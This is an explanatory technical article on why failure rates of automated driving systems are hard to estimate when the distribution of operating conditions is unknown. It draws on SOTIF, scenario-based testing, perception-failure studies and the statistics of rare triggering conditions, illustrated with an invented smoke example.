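# Estimating failure rates for autonomous driving when the distribution of operating conditions is unknown

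## What a failure rate is and where the input distribution enters it

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without continuous human control. Its failure rate is the probability of a defined failure, such as a collision with a pedestrian, per mile, per hour or per driving situation. Engineers and regulators use this rate to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough to release, often by comparing it with accident statistics for human drivers.

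A failure rate depends on driving conditions as well as on the vehicle. The same car with the same software will fail more often in a foggy city than in a clear one, because fog makes pedestrians harder to detect. The overall rate is therefore an average of the failure rates in different conditions, weighted by how often the vehicle encounters each one. Nobody can list all the conditions or measure all the weights, and a few rare conditions can account for most failures.

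### The driving system and its operating conditions

Most systems combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists the functions that work on the sensor data as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the data into objects with positions and speeds, mostly using deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples without a written specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Prediction estimates where other road users may go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking. Errors in earlier functions affect later ones, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake.

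A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as road types, weather, speeds and places. An ODD might include motorways in rain at up to 60 miles per hour and exclude snow. It doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the ODD with the "operational profile" of software engineering, which is a probability distribution over the inputs a program receives in use, and describes an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution. The missing distribution is called the operating distribution, and it gives the true probabilities with which a deployed vehicle meets each kind of input. A test drive, dataset or simulation has its own probabilities, called the test distribution, which may differ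 from the operating distribution.

Engineers usually describe the inputs as scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic scenes that include the road, the weather and the movements of everyone involved. A "logical" scenario gives its parameters as ranges, for example a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car 5 to 30 metres ahead. A "concrete" scenario fixes every value so that a test team can run it. All situations that share one set of parameters make up a scenario class.

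### Failures in which nothing breaks

ISO 26262, a long-standing standard for car makers, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. A vehicle that drives by its sensors can also cause harm when every part is working. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such cases. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from limits of the specification or of the system's performance. The causes the standard lists include the inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variation in the sensor input, both of which ISO considers particularly relevant to machine learning.

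Such a limit does no damage until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for curves. The system works as intended on a straight road, but a slower vehicle ahead on a curve is the triggering condition. The same situation would not be a triggering condition for a vehicle with a wider radar field of view, so a list of triggering conditions drawn up for one vehicle does not necessarily apply to another.

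ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the unknown, hazardous area as small as possible. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area on the usual diagram represents the number of scenarios, not their risk, which also depends on how probable they are and how severe the harm would be. One unknown scenario that occurs every week can matter more than a thousand that each occur once a century. ISO asks for an explicit evaluation of the risk from known scenarios, but the evidence for unknown ones has to come from statistical testing, and so from some estimate of a failure rate.

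### The rate as a weighted sum

Let p(i) be the probability that the vehicle meets input i in operation, and f(i) the probability that it fails when it does. The failure rate is

λ = Σ p(i) · f(i), summed over all inputs i.

A test team can measure f(i) for any input it can reproduce, but testing cannot determine p(i), which depends on roads, weather, other people and where the operator sends the vehicle.

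The failure rate can depend heavily on p(i), as a hypothetical vehicle illustrates. In ordinary driving, the vehicle fails once per ten million miles. In one mile out of every million, smoke from a fire drifts across an unlit road, and neither the cameras nor the lidar can see through it reliably. The vehicle fails in half of those miles.

| Condition | Share of miles | Failure probability per mile | Contribution to the rate |
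|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.999999 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Smoke across an unlit road | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All driving | 1 | | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The true rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, or one failure in 1.7 million miles, and five sixths of it comes from smoky miles. If engineers halve the failure rate in ordinary driving, the total falls by only a twelfth. If a dry summer doubles the share of smoky miles, the total nearly doubles, with no change to the vehicle.

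### Burton's formulation

Simon Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, set out how a safety argument gets from an ideal requirement to a number that somebody can measure. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, begins with a safety contract:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i)).

Here, I is the set of all inputs, and M_S is the machine-learning system, including any step that filters the trained model's output. A is a set of assumptions about the surroundings and the technical context, and G is a set of guarantees about the output. The guarantees must hold whenever the assumptions do. For a pedestrian detector, Burton's guarantee is that in any sequence of N images, the system correctly detects each pedestrian within a critical range often enough, and with a small enough position error, to avoid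 a collision. Engineers have to choose N and the error limits for each application.

A single bad input breaks this contract, and nobody can check every possible image. Burton therefore relaxes it into an acceptance criterion. Let P_ODD(i) be the probability of input i within the ODD, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The system is acceptably safe if

(sum of P_ODD(i) over inputs where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P_ODD(i) over inputs where A holds) ≥ AC.

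The left side is the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the lowest acceptable value of that probability. Such a limit can be derived from traffic statistics, and ISO (2022) gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres. The failure rate is 1 minus the left side, so the criterion limits the weighted sum λ to at most 1 − AC.

For the invented vehicle, the left side is 0.9999994 when counted per mile. If the designers add "no smoke" to the assumptions, both sums exclude the smoky miles and the left side rises to 0.9999999, even though the vehicle meets as much smoke as before. A rate computed under assumptions is therefore no more reliable than the evidence that the assumptions hold on the road. Burton asks for a separate argument on this point but does not develop it.

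The acceptance criterion still contains P_ODD, which in Burton's words "can never be perfectly characterized" for systems as complex as automated driving, since the inputs are too many and too changeable. His last step replaces it with a count. The measured failure rate is

λ_MS = (number of inputs where A holds and G fails) ÷ (number of inputs where A holds),

and the system passes if 1 − λ_MS is greater than AC. The symbol I has changed its meaning along the way: it now covers only the unique inputs that somebody has measured. P_ODD has gone. Every input counts once, which amounts, as Burton states, to assuming that all inputs may occur with equal probability.

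How much harm this does depends on where the inputs came from. If the test team draws its miles at random from the operating distribution, common conditions appear more often than rare ones, so the plain count weights them correctly even if nobody knows the weights. If the team picks its tests by hand, the count can be far off. In a test of 1,000 ordinary miles and 1,000 smoky miles, about 500 of the 2,000 end in failure, which gives a measured rate of 0.25, over 400,000 times the true one. If the team leaves out the smoky miles, the count underestimates the failure rate. Removing duplicates from a dataset also pushes it towards equal weights, because the repeats reflect how often each condition occurs.

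Burton advises engineers to choose inputs that reflect the expected distribution in the ODD. He also wants test samples that can expose failures, because machine-learning failures do not spread evenly over the inputs. These two demands conflict because smoke is so rare in the invented vehicle's driving that a sample with enough of it to study would no longer reflect the expected distribution.

### Frames, scenarios and miles

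Zhao and colleagues define the same quantity at the level of scenarios. Their probability of failure per scenario, written pfs or θ, is the chance that the vehicle fails in a concrete scenario picked at random from the operating distribution:

θ = ∫ 1[x causes a failure] · Op(x) dx, taken over all concrete scenarios x in the ODD.

Op(x) is the operating distribution, and the bracket equals 1 if scenario x ends in failure and 0 if it does not. "Failure" may mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a moment when a human takes over, as long as the assessor settles on one. If Burton's assumptions hold throughout the ODD and each input is a concrete scenario, θ is simply 1 minus the left side of his criterion. When engineers divide the ODD into n logical scenarios, the integral becomes a sum,

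θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ,

where Opⱼ is the probability of logical scenario j and θⱼ the failure probability inside it.

The input distribution enters this sum twice, as the factors Opⱼ and within each θⱼ, which is an average over the concrete scenarios of its class. The invented vehicle fails in half of the smoky miles because smoke density and obstacle distance vary. A test team that picks only the densest smoke will measure a failure rate close to 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept that scenario tests can yield a reliability estimate, provided the estimate uses information about the distribution both within logical scenarios and across them.

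Rates per frame, per scenario and per mile are different quantities, and converting between them takes more than a change of units. A frame is a single camera image or lidar scan. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a neural network on about 24,650 labelled appearances of people in street images, and the network missed 35 per cent of them. A car with this detector would hit a smaller share of the pedestrians it meets, because each pedestrian appears in many frames as the car approaches.

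The same rate of missed braking per time step can produce very different collision rates, depending on how the misses cluster in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analysed a car approaching a stationary vehicle over at most 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. If the car wrongly fails to brake in fewer than 19 of those steps, harder braking later makes up for it and no collision follows. With 19 or more, a collision becomes possible. Suppose that braking drops out in 1 per cent of all steps. If the dropouts are independent, the chance of 19 or more in one approach is around 10⁻¹⁵. If they all occur in the one approach out of a hundred where the vehicle ahead has an odd shape that the detector never recognises, the car crashes in one approach out of a hundred. A triggering condition such as fog or an odd shape tends to produce clustered dropouts because it persists from one frame to the next.

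Converting a rate per scenario to a rate per mile is easier. Zhao and colleagues treat a drive as a random sequence of concrete scenarios, so the rate per mile is roughly θ times the number of scenarios in a mile. At two scenarios per mile, 6 × 10⁻⁷ per mile corresponds to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per scenario. An analyst who divides the same drive into shorter scenarios gets a lower rate for an equally dangerous car, so a rate per scenario means little unless the analyst says what counts as one. The weights must also use the same unit as the rate. If the invented vehicle drives through smoke at a sixth of its usual speed, smoke accounts for one in a million of its miles but about six in a million of its hours.

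### Too few samples, wrong weights, missing conditions

An estimate of λ can be wrong because the testers have too few samples, weight the operating conditions incorrectly, or have no data on some condition. These problems have different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

A familiar statistical problem is having too few samples. Suppose the invented vehicle drives ten million miles chosen at random from its operating distribution. It should fail about six times, but chance alone could easily make that three or nine, and the estimate would then be half the true rate or one and a half times it. More miles of the same kind fix this. The shortage can be extreme within a single condition. Herd and colleagues had exactly one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, so the raw detection rate is zero. Their Bayesian method, which starts from a prior guess of one half, returns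 0.33 and rightly marks it as highly uncertain, but the estimate is above zero only because of the prior.

Collecting more data from the same streets does not correct wrong weights. In the same images, people in fog at dawn or dusk made up 22 of the 24,650 appearances, fewer than one in a thousand, and the detector found five of them, so they barely affect the overall figure of 65 per cent. In a town where one pedestrian in ten appears in such fog, the same detector would find about 61 per cent. Herd and colleagues allow for part of the problem by estimating the detection rate separately for each situation and combining the estimates by frequency. Their stated uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple pooled count, partly because the dataset fixes the frequencies only roughly. Their central estimate is still 0.653, because the frequencies come from the same images. The wider margin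 covers random error in those frequencies, but not the possibility that the car will meet different traffic from that in the images.

The invented vehicle is more sensitive. If its engineers know about the smoke and that half of the smoky miles end in failure, but estimate that one mile in ten million is smoky, they calculate a failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, a quarter of the true rate. Zhao and colleagues find a similar split when they compare a simulator with the road. Extra runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulator's bias, which remains until someone improves the simulator.

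A missing condition has no term in the sum at all. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, show where it drops out. They bound the probability of a harm by adding up chains of events, each of which starts with a triggering condition T, leads to a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E, and ends in the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B given T) · P(E given B, T) · P(H given E, B, T).

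One of their chains starts with plates of ice on the roof of a truck. The car cannot observe the truck's load well, so it keeps its normal distance, and then the ice falls. The operating distribution enters through the factor P(T), which is how often such trucks drive ahead of the car. The inequality holds only if the harm always arises through a chain that somebody has identified. Engineers who have never thought of ice on trucks will have no T to estimate. Even if they later learned how often such trucks appear, they would have no measured failure probability to multiply by that frequency.

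Random driving partly solves this problem. A car that covers its real operating area will eventually encounter smoke, even if nobody anticipated it, though this can take several million miles if only one mile in a million is smoky. Smoke then becomes a known condition with too few samples. The team will not discover it by repeating a fixed set of tests that doesn't include smoke.

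## Why the distribution of driving inputs cannot be fully known

Nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution, as Burton claims, because there are too many possible inputs, any manageable description of them omits details that matter, new objects and situations keep appearing, the world changes, and the vehicle affects what it encounters. It may still be possible to estimate the failure rate, which is a single number, but that depends largely on how perception fails.

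### Too many possible inputs

A colour camera with 1920 × 1080 pixels records three brightness values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. It could produce 256 to the power of 6,220,800 different images, a number with about 15 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but those that show streets are still far too many to list, and the same image almost never occurs twice.

Engineers replace images with descriptions. Suppose they use 20 attributes, such as rain, lighting, road type and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and allow five values for each. Even this coarse scheme has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. If 10,000 cars each encountered a new combination every second, they would need about 300 years to see every combination once. Estimating how often each combination occurs would take even longer, because it requires many sightings.

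Many combinations, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, never occur, and statisticians can shorten the task by assuming some structure. If all 20 attributes were independent, 80 numbers would describe the whole distribution, because each attribute has four free probabilities. But weather, light and traffic are related. Suppose that 1 per cent of driving hours are foggy and 30 per cent are dark. Under independence, 0.3 per cent of hours would be both. If two thirds of the foggy hours are dark, the true share is 0.67 per cent, more than twice as much. Allowing for relationships between all pairs of attributes adds 3,040 numbers, which a large fleet could perhaps estimate, and allowing for all groups of three adds another 72,960. At some point the engineers have to assume that the remaining interactions don't matter, and they have the least data to check this assumption for rare combinations. Zhao and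 colleagues also point out that the boundaries between values are arbitrary when the underlying quantity, such as speed or rain intensity, is continuous.

### Details that a description leaves out

A scenario description might read "adult crosses from the right, 20 metres ahead, in rain". It omits the colour of the coat, the texture of the wall behind, the glare from a wet road and the dirt on the camera lens, any of which may decide whether a neural network detects the person. Many different images x fit one description d, and the failure probability for the description is an average over them:

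f(d) = Σ p(x given d) · f(x), summed over all images x that fit d.

Knowing the exact probability of every scenario description d would not be enough to determine the distribution of driving inputs x, because that also requires p(x given d), the distribution of inputs for each description.

Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothing. A hypothetical detector might miss 1 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary coats and 20 per cent of those in yellow ones. In a town where 2 per cent of the people who cross in rain wear yellow, it would miss about 1.4 per cent of everyone crossing in rain. In a town where 20 per cent wear yellow, it would miss 4.8 per cent, even if the scenario descriptions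 and their frequencies were identical in both towns.

Engineers can add attributes to capture such details. Many datasets, for example, record how much of a pedestrian is hidden but not which part. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors when particular joints were hidden and when they were visible. The average gap was 21.1 per cent for joints of the lower body, 12.2 per cent for the upper body and 4.7 per cent for the head. A pedestrian behind a parked car, with only head and shoulders visible, is therefore harder to detect than the label "partly occluded" suggests. Recording which part is hidden would improve the description, but each new attribute with five values multiplies the number of combinations by five.

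Some details are missing from the data altogether. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) leaves weather and lighting out of its analysis because datasets record them for a whole scene. A label of "rain" applies equally to every pedestrian in the frame, so it cannot explain why a camera detected one and missed another. Explaining this would require an estimate of the light on each person or the reflectance of their clothes, which, according to the paper, no dataset provides.

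### Objects and combinations that nobody listed

If engineers list the possible cases, the weighted sum leaves out any situation that isn't on the list. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that no such list can be complete, because "literally anything physically possible can happen in reality". They consider motorways comparatively simple, but even there designers could overlook cyclists and pedestrians, whom the law bans from motorways.

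Robotaxis have already met many situations that their designers apparently did not plan for. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes one that was following an articulated bus. It tracked the front half, ignored the back half and crashed into it. Other vehicles dragged downed power lines along a street or drove through a construction zone into wet concrete.

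A situation can also be new even when every object in it is familiar. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Pedestrians, poles and stop signs all appear in any reasonable training set, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine.

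Engineers can add a category for "anything else" and try to estimate its total probability. However, the category has no stable failure rate, because it includes objects as different as a harmless inflatable decoration and a fallen power line. The set of all possible camera images avoids this problem in principle, because it contains pictures of every object that could exist, but it is far too large to use.

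### Changes in roads, vehicles and sensors

An operating distribution applies to a particular period. Marko and colleagues list new traffic signs and rules among the reasons manufacturers must keep improving automated vehicles after selling them. They also expect hardware changes and software updates to leave fleets with many different configurations. A new camera, or an old one with a scratched lens, changes the images that reach the neural network even if the street stays the same. Inputs also vary by season, so a company that collects its data in summer will record few people in heavy parkas.

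The frequencies of rare conditions are the hardest to estimate because they take longest to measure. Estimating a frequency to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 occurrences. If smoke occurs on one mile in a million, as in the invented vehicle's case, observing it 100 times would take about 100 million miles, or two years of driving for 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year. By then the fire season may have lengthened and the city may have lit some of the roads, so the average over those two years may differ from the frequency in the coming year. Zhao and colleagues note that statistical models of vehicle safety often assume a constant failure rate, and that software updates and changing environments can break this assumption, although it may still be a useful approximation.

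### The vehicle's effect on what it meets

Recordings of human drivers seem an obvious source for the missing probabilities. They show what human drivers meet, and an automated vehicle may meet something else because it drives differently. If it keeps a longer gap on the motorway, more cars will cut in ahead of it. If it always gives way to pedestrians, they may learn to step out in front of it. The failure rate of a vehicle with software version v is therefore

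λ(v) = Σ p(i, v) · f(i, v),

and an update can change both the frequency of an input and the probability of failing on it.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out that automated vehicles can crash in different ways from human-driven ones, and that it is unclear how well test scenarios based on human crashes in national databases correspond to real conditions, especially when the automated vehicle interacts with people. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, warns that making its data comparable with recordings of everyday human driving may take considerable sampling effort.

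The operator's choice of routes also affects which driving inputs a car encounters. According to *Learning Driver Models for Automated Vehicles via Knowledge Sharing and Personalization* (2023), companies have collected most of their open-road data on dedicated routes and sites, with limited exposure to the variety of traffic. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of them were in or near the small Tenderloin district, one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls. Cars sent there will encounter more fire engines than the city's average driver does.

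Autonomous vehicles can also create conditions they then have to handle. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which a nearby concert overloaded the phone network and many robotaxis lost their mobile connection, then became stranded. A stranded robotaxi is an obstacle for the next one, and recordings of human-driven traffic would not show how often this happens.

### Limits without weights

The ODD removes some of this uncertainty by setting limits on roads, speeds and weather, but it does not specify how often each condition occurs. An ODD that includes both clear air and smoke fits a city where one mile in a million is smoky as well as a city where one in ten is. Given only the ODD, the invented vehicle's failure rate could be anywhere between 10⁻⁷, the rate on ordinary miles, and 0.5, the rate on smoky miles.

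Lists of test scenarios also don't show how likely each scenario is. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022) criticises methods that generate scenarios without a known probability density for their parameters. Without those probabilities, the test results can't show how the vehicle will perform on the road.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026), by Fabian Hüger of the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, shows how much the choice of test images can change a result. The study considered pedestrian detection in German cities by day and night, but automatic brightness checks marked only two of its 1,000 images as night scenes and three as showing glare. That count does not show how often a car will drive in the dark. Hüger then drew 200 images in different ways and counted those that belonged to at least one risky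 category and contained a missed pedestrian. With the same detector, the share was 34.0 per cent in a random draw and 98.5 per cent when he picked the images with the highest risk scores. The share rose partly because 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to no risky category and so could never count. Hüger treats the figures as a measure of how efficiently the selection finds failures, not as estimates of general performance.

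A limit on the worst condition can sometimes replace the weights. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, write the overall error rate A as a mix of the rates A(c) in separate conditions c, where π(c) is the share of each condition:

A = Σ π(c) · A(c) ≤ the largest A(c).

If a detector's failure rate stays within a limit both in rain and in clear weather, it stays within that limit for any mixture of the two. This holds only if the inputs within each condition are distributed as they will be in operation. The category "rain" leaves out how heavy the rain is, so a detector that meets the limit on recordings of light rain may exceed it in heavy rain. The bound is also useless when the failure rate in the worst condition is very high, as it is in smoke for the invented vehicle.

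### Whether an estimate needs the full distribution

The case for the unknowable distribution can prove too much. Opinion pollsters do not know the joint distribution of age, income, religion and temperament among voters, yet they can estimate the share who will vote for a party from a random sample. In the same way, the failure probability θ defined by Zhao and colleagues is the total probability of one set of scenarios, those that cause a failure:

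θ = P(x belongs to F), where F is the set of failure-causing scenarios.

Estimating θ requires only the weight of F, not the rest of the distribution. If n scenarios are drawn at random from the operating distribution, the standard error of the observed failure share is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which does not depend on the number of possible images.

Random driving eventually encounters conditions that nobody anticipated. The camera also captures details that a description of the scene could omit, such as coats and glare, and the sample includes other road users' reactions to how the vehicle drives. However, the sample can become outdated because it describes a past period and a particular software version. It must also come from the routes that the vehicle will serve. The main drawback is the amount of driving required, because failures are so rare that few samples contain any.

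Most test programmes therefore choose their scenarios or simulate them, and then they need to know where F lies. This is feasible when failures depend on a few measurable factors. Take a car that detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and fails only if it cannot stop in time. With a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, it fails when the distance to the obstacle is less than

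v·t + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a reaction time of half a second needs 35 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road, where it can brake at 5 m/s². To calculate the failure rate, engineers need to know how often obstacles appear at each distance, for each combination of speed and road grip. The colour of the obstacle, the texture of the background and nearly everything else in the image do not enter the calculation.

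A description of driving inputs is good enough for estimating failure rates if all inputs that share it have the same failure probability, or if the details it leaves out occur in the same proportions in tests as on the road. The first condition rarely holds for a car that depends on learned perception, because the boundary its neural network learned between pedestrians and background need not follow any attribute that engineers have a name for. Whether it does is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by trying to predict perception failures from measurable properties.

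### Properties that predict a missed object

*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) examines three camera detectors and three lidar detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore. The camera detectors found 52 to 57 per cent of the labelled pedestrians, and the lidar detectors found 63 to 85 per cent. The paper relates each miss to the weather and to the pedestrian's distance, size, posture, speed and visibility, first one factor at a time and then with a statistical model that allows for interactions between factors.

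For camera detectors, the best predictors of a missed pedestrian were distance, apparent size and occlusion. Misses by lidar detectors depended more on posture and movement, and were more likely when people were standing, sitting or lying down. For PointPillars, unlike the other two lidar detectors, the length of the pedestrian's bounding box mattered most. A list of the conditions in which one detector fails may therefore be wrong for its replacement. Kuznietsov and colleagues also caution that several statistical models can predict misses equally well while ranking the factors differently, so their ranking does not establish what causes a miss.

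Weather seemed to have little effect in these data, which contained hardly any bad weather. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, whereas in fog it is typically less than half a kilometre. Rain never exceeded 3.4 millimetres per hour, well short of heavy rain, and the lowest temperature was 21.7 °C. No analysis of such a dataset could reveal a failure in dense fog.

Cao and colleagues studied about 400,000 objects from three datasets, nuScenes, KITTI and Waymo. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and recorded whether both, one or neither found each object. On nuScenes, neither detector found 31.2 per cent of the objects. That share was 5.2 per cent for objects within 10 metres and 58.3 per cent for those beyond 50 metres. They also trained a model to predict which detectors would find an object from its distance, direction, visibility, type, size and the number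 of laser points on it. They scored the model with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

| Objects | F1, averaged over the four outcomes |
|---|---|
| All distances, one model | 0.691 |
| 0–10 metres | 0.913 |
| 10–30 metres | 0.671 |
| 30–50 metres | 0.642 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 0.894 |

Prediction is good where nearly everything or nearly nothing is visible, and worst between 10 and 50 metres, where a car at city speeds has to decide whether to brake. The single model reached 0.81 for the most important outcome, a miss by both sensors. That is useful for improving a detector, but a set of failure-causing inputs identified with this much error is a poor basis for claiming a failure rate of one in a million.

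The factors also interact. An object that is both far away and covered by few laser points is harder to detect than the two separate effects would suggest, and in the model this interaction had a larger effect than viewing direction. The most important factor also changed with range. Close to the car it was the number of laser points, and farther away it became object type, then object size, and finally distance itself. Engineers who assume that each factor contributes separately will therefore misjudge the combinations for which they have little data.

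A strong cause of failure can hide weaker ones. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) filtered out small pedestrians before searching for conditions in which detectors fail. Small size often goes with distance or occlusion, and it could otherwise have dominated the search and hidden new weaknesses. The filter makes other causes easier to find, but it leaves small or distant pedestrians out of the results.

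### Performance under changed conditions

A second group of studies tests systems in conditions that differ from those in which they were trained or calibrated. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measured how well camera-based driving systems performed when their own decisions controlled the vehicle, and compared each system's accuracy in new conditions with its accuracy in familiar ones.

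| Change | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.15% |
| Day to night | 31.00% |
| Cars to animals as the other road users | 10.27% |
| Dry weather to rain | 6.86% |
| Rural to urban and day to night | 28.6% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

A new setting and darkness together caused an average loss of 28.6 per cent, slightly less than either alone. If the two effects had combined independently, the loss would have been about 52 per cent. A change of season together with darkness caused a loss of 81.0 per cent. Nobody could have calculated these combined losses from the separate effects. The direction of the change also matters, since moving from night to day caused a loss of 67.4 per cent, more than twice the loss from day to night.

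*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detections in clear, foggy, rainy and night-time scenes. The detector still found the main types of vehicle in fog, but in its night-time example it found a nearby vehicle and missed several pedestrians and buses around it. In road tests for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly blocked a stop sign while a car approached. At 25 miles per hour, the system persistently failed to detect the sign, which left the car in an unsafe condition.

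Patel and Jung tested whether a safety threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. They trained groups of four PointPillars networks to detect cars in lidar data and measured uncertainty by the networks' disagreement or low confidence. They rejected detections whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which they chose to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit. They then applied the same threshold at a greater distance, in rain, or to another dataset with its own detector.

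Before any threshold was applied, the share of wrong detections on KITTI rose from 0.34 near the car to 0.76 farther away. On nuScenes, it rose from 0.33 in clear weather to 0.42 in rain. With a threshold chosen in clear weather for a limit of 0.1, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted was 0.09 in clear weather and 0.17 in rain. A common measure of how well uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections was slightly better in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844), so it did not indicate the problem. The threshold failed because rain scenes had more wrong detections, and these were distributed differently across frames. Rain may not be the only cause, since the rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic.

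The images provide much less evidence than their number suggests, because consecutive frames show the same cars on the same road. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent observation, 168 of their 240 comparisons showed whether the limit still held. When they counted each continuous recording once, only 5 did. Showing that a limit of 1 per cent holds takes about 300 independent recordings, even if the detector makes no accepted error in any of them, and each half of the rain comparison had between 9 and 12.

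## How rare triggering conditions distort a measured rate

A dozen rainy recordings provide some evidence about rain, but a test may contain no example of a rarer triggering condition. The measured rate then covers only the conditions that occurred during the test, and the error can be large. The invented vehicle fails in half of its smoky miles and otherwise once per ten million miles, so a test without smoke would reflect only the lower rate.

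### The chance of missing a condition

Let s be the share of miles in which a condition occurs. If each mile is an independent draw from the operating distribution, a test of t miles misses the condition altogether with probability

(1 − s)^t ≈ e^(−s·t).

Smoke occurs on one mile in a million, so about 90% of 100,000-mile tests will include no smoke (e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90). Even with careful analysis, those tests can reflect only the failure rate in ordinary driving, 10⁻⁷ per mile, which is one-sixth of the true overall rate.

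| Test miles | Chance of no smoky mile | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 million | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 10 million | 0.00005 | 6 | 0.002 |

If smoke is present on one mile in a million, a vehicle must drive about three million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. For a condition present on a share s of miles, the distance is about 3/s. Even a vehicle that meets smoke may drive through it without failing, and the team may never notice that smoke is a problem.

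More computing power does not shorten this wait. Suppose a team records 100,000 smoke-free miles and replays them a thousand times in simulation, with small random changes to the speeds and gaps. This produces 100 million simulated miles and about ten failures, so the estimated rate is about 10⁻⁷ per mile. The usual 95 per cent interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, well below the true rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, point out that simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to observe rare events. Simulation does allow a car with a human driver to collect many of those miles.

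### Too low in most tests, far too high in a few

The number of failures divided by the number of miles is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. This means that if many teams ran the same random test, the average of their results would equal the true rate. A typical result can still be far from the true rate.

If each team drove 100,000 miles, about 94 per cent of them would record no failure and measure a rate of zero. Nearly all the rest would record one failure and measure 10⁻⁵ per mile, about 17 times the true rate. No team could measure a rate close to the true 6 × 10⁻⁷, because the lowest rate above zero that it could measure is 10⁻⁵. The average across teams matches the true rate only because the few high results balance the many zeros.

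Splitting the tests by whether they contain smoke shows the cause. In the roughly 90 per cent without smoke, the measured rate averages 10⁻⁷. In the rest, it averages 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, nine times the true rate, because even one smoky mile in 100,000 is ten times smoke's real share.

Koopman uses a lottery to explain why training data lack the events that matter most. A sample of a million Powerball tickets is unlikely to include a grand prize winner, because the odds of winning are about 1 in 292 million. The sample would also give a poor estimate of the average payout. About 291 in 292 samples of that size would miss the grand prize and understate the average, and the other would greatly overstate it.

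This skew affects decisions as well as estimates. If ten companies test identical vehicles for 100,000 miles each, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one records a failure. Any company that does will probably delay its release and look for the fault, while the others release cars with the same fault. A regulator who approves every vehicle that passes its test without a failure will mostly approve vehicles that did not encounter their worst condition during the test.

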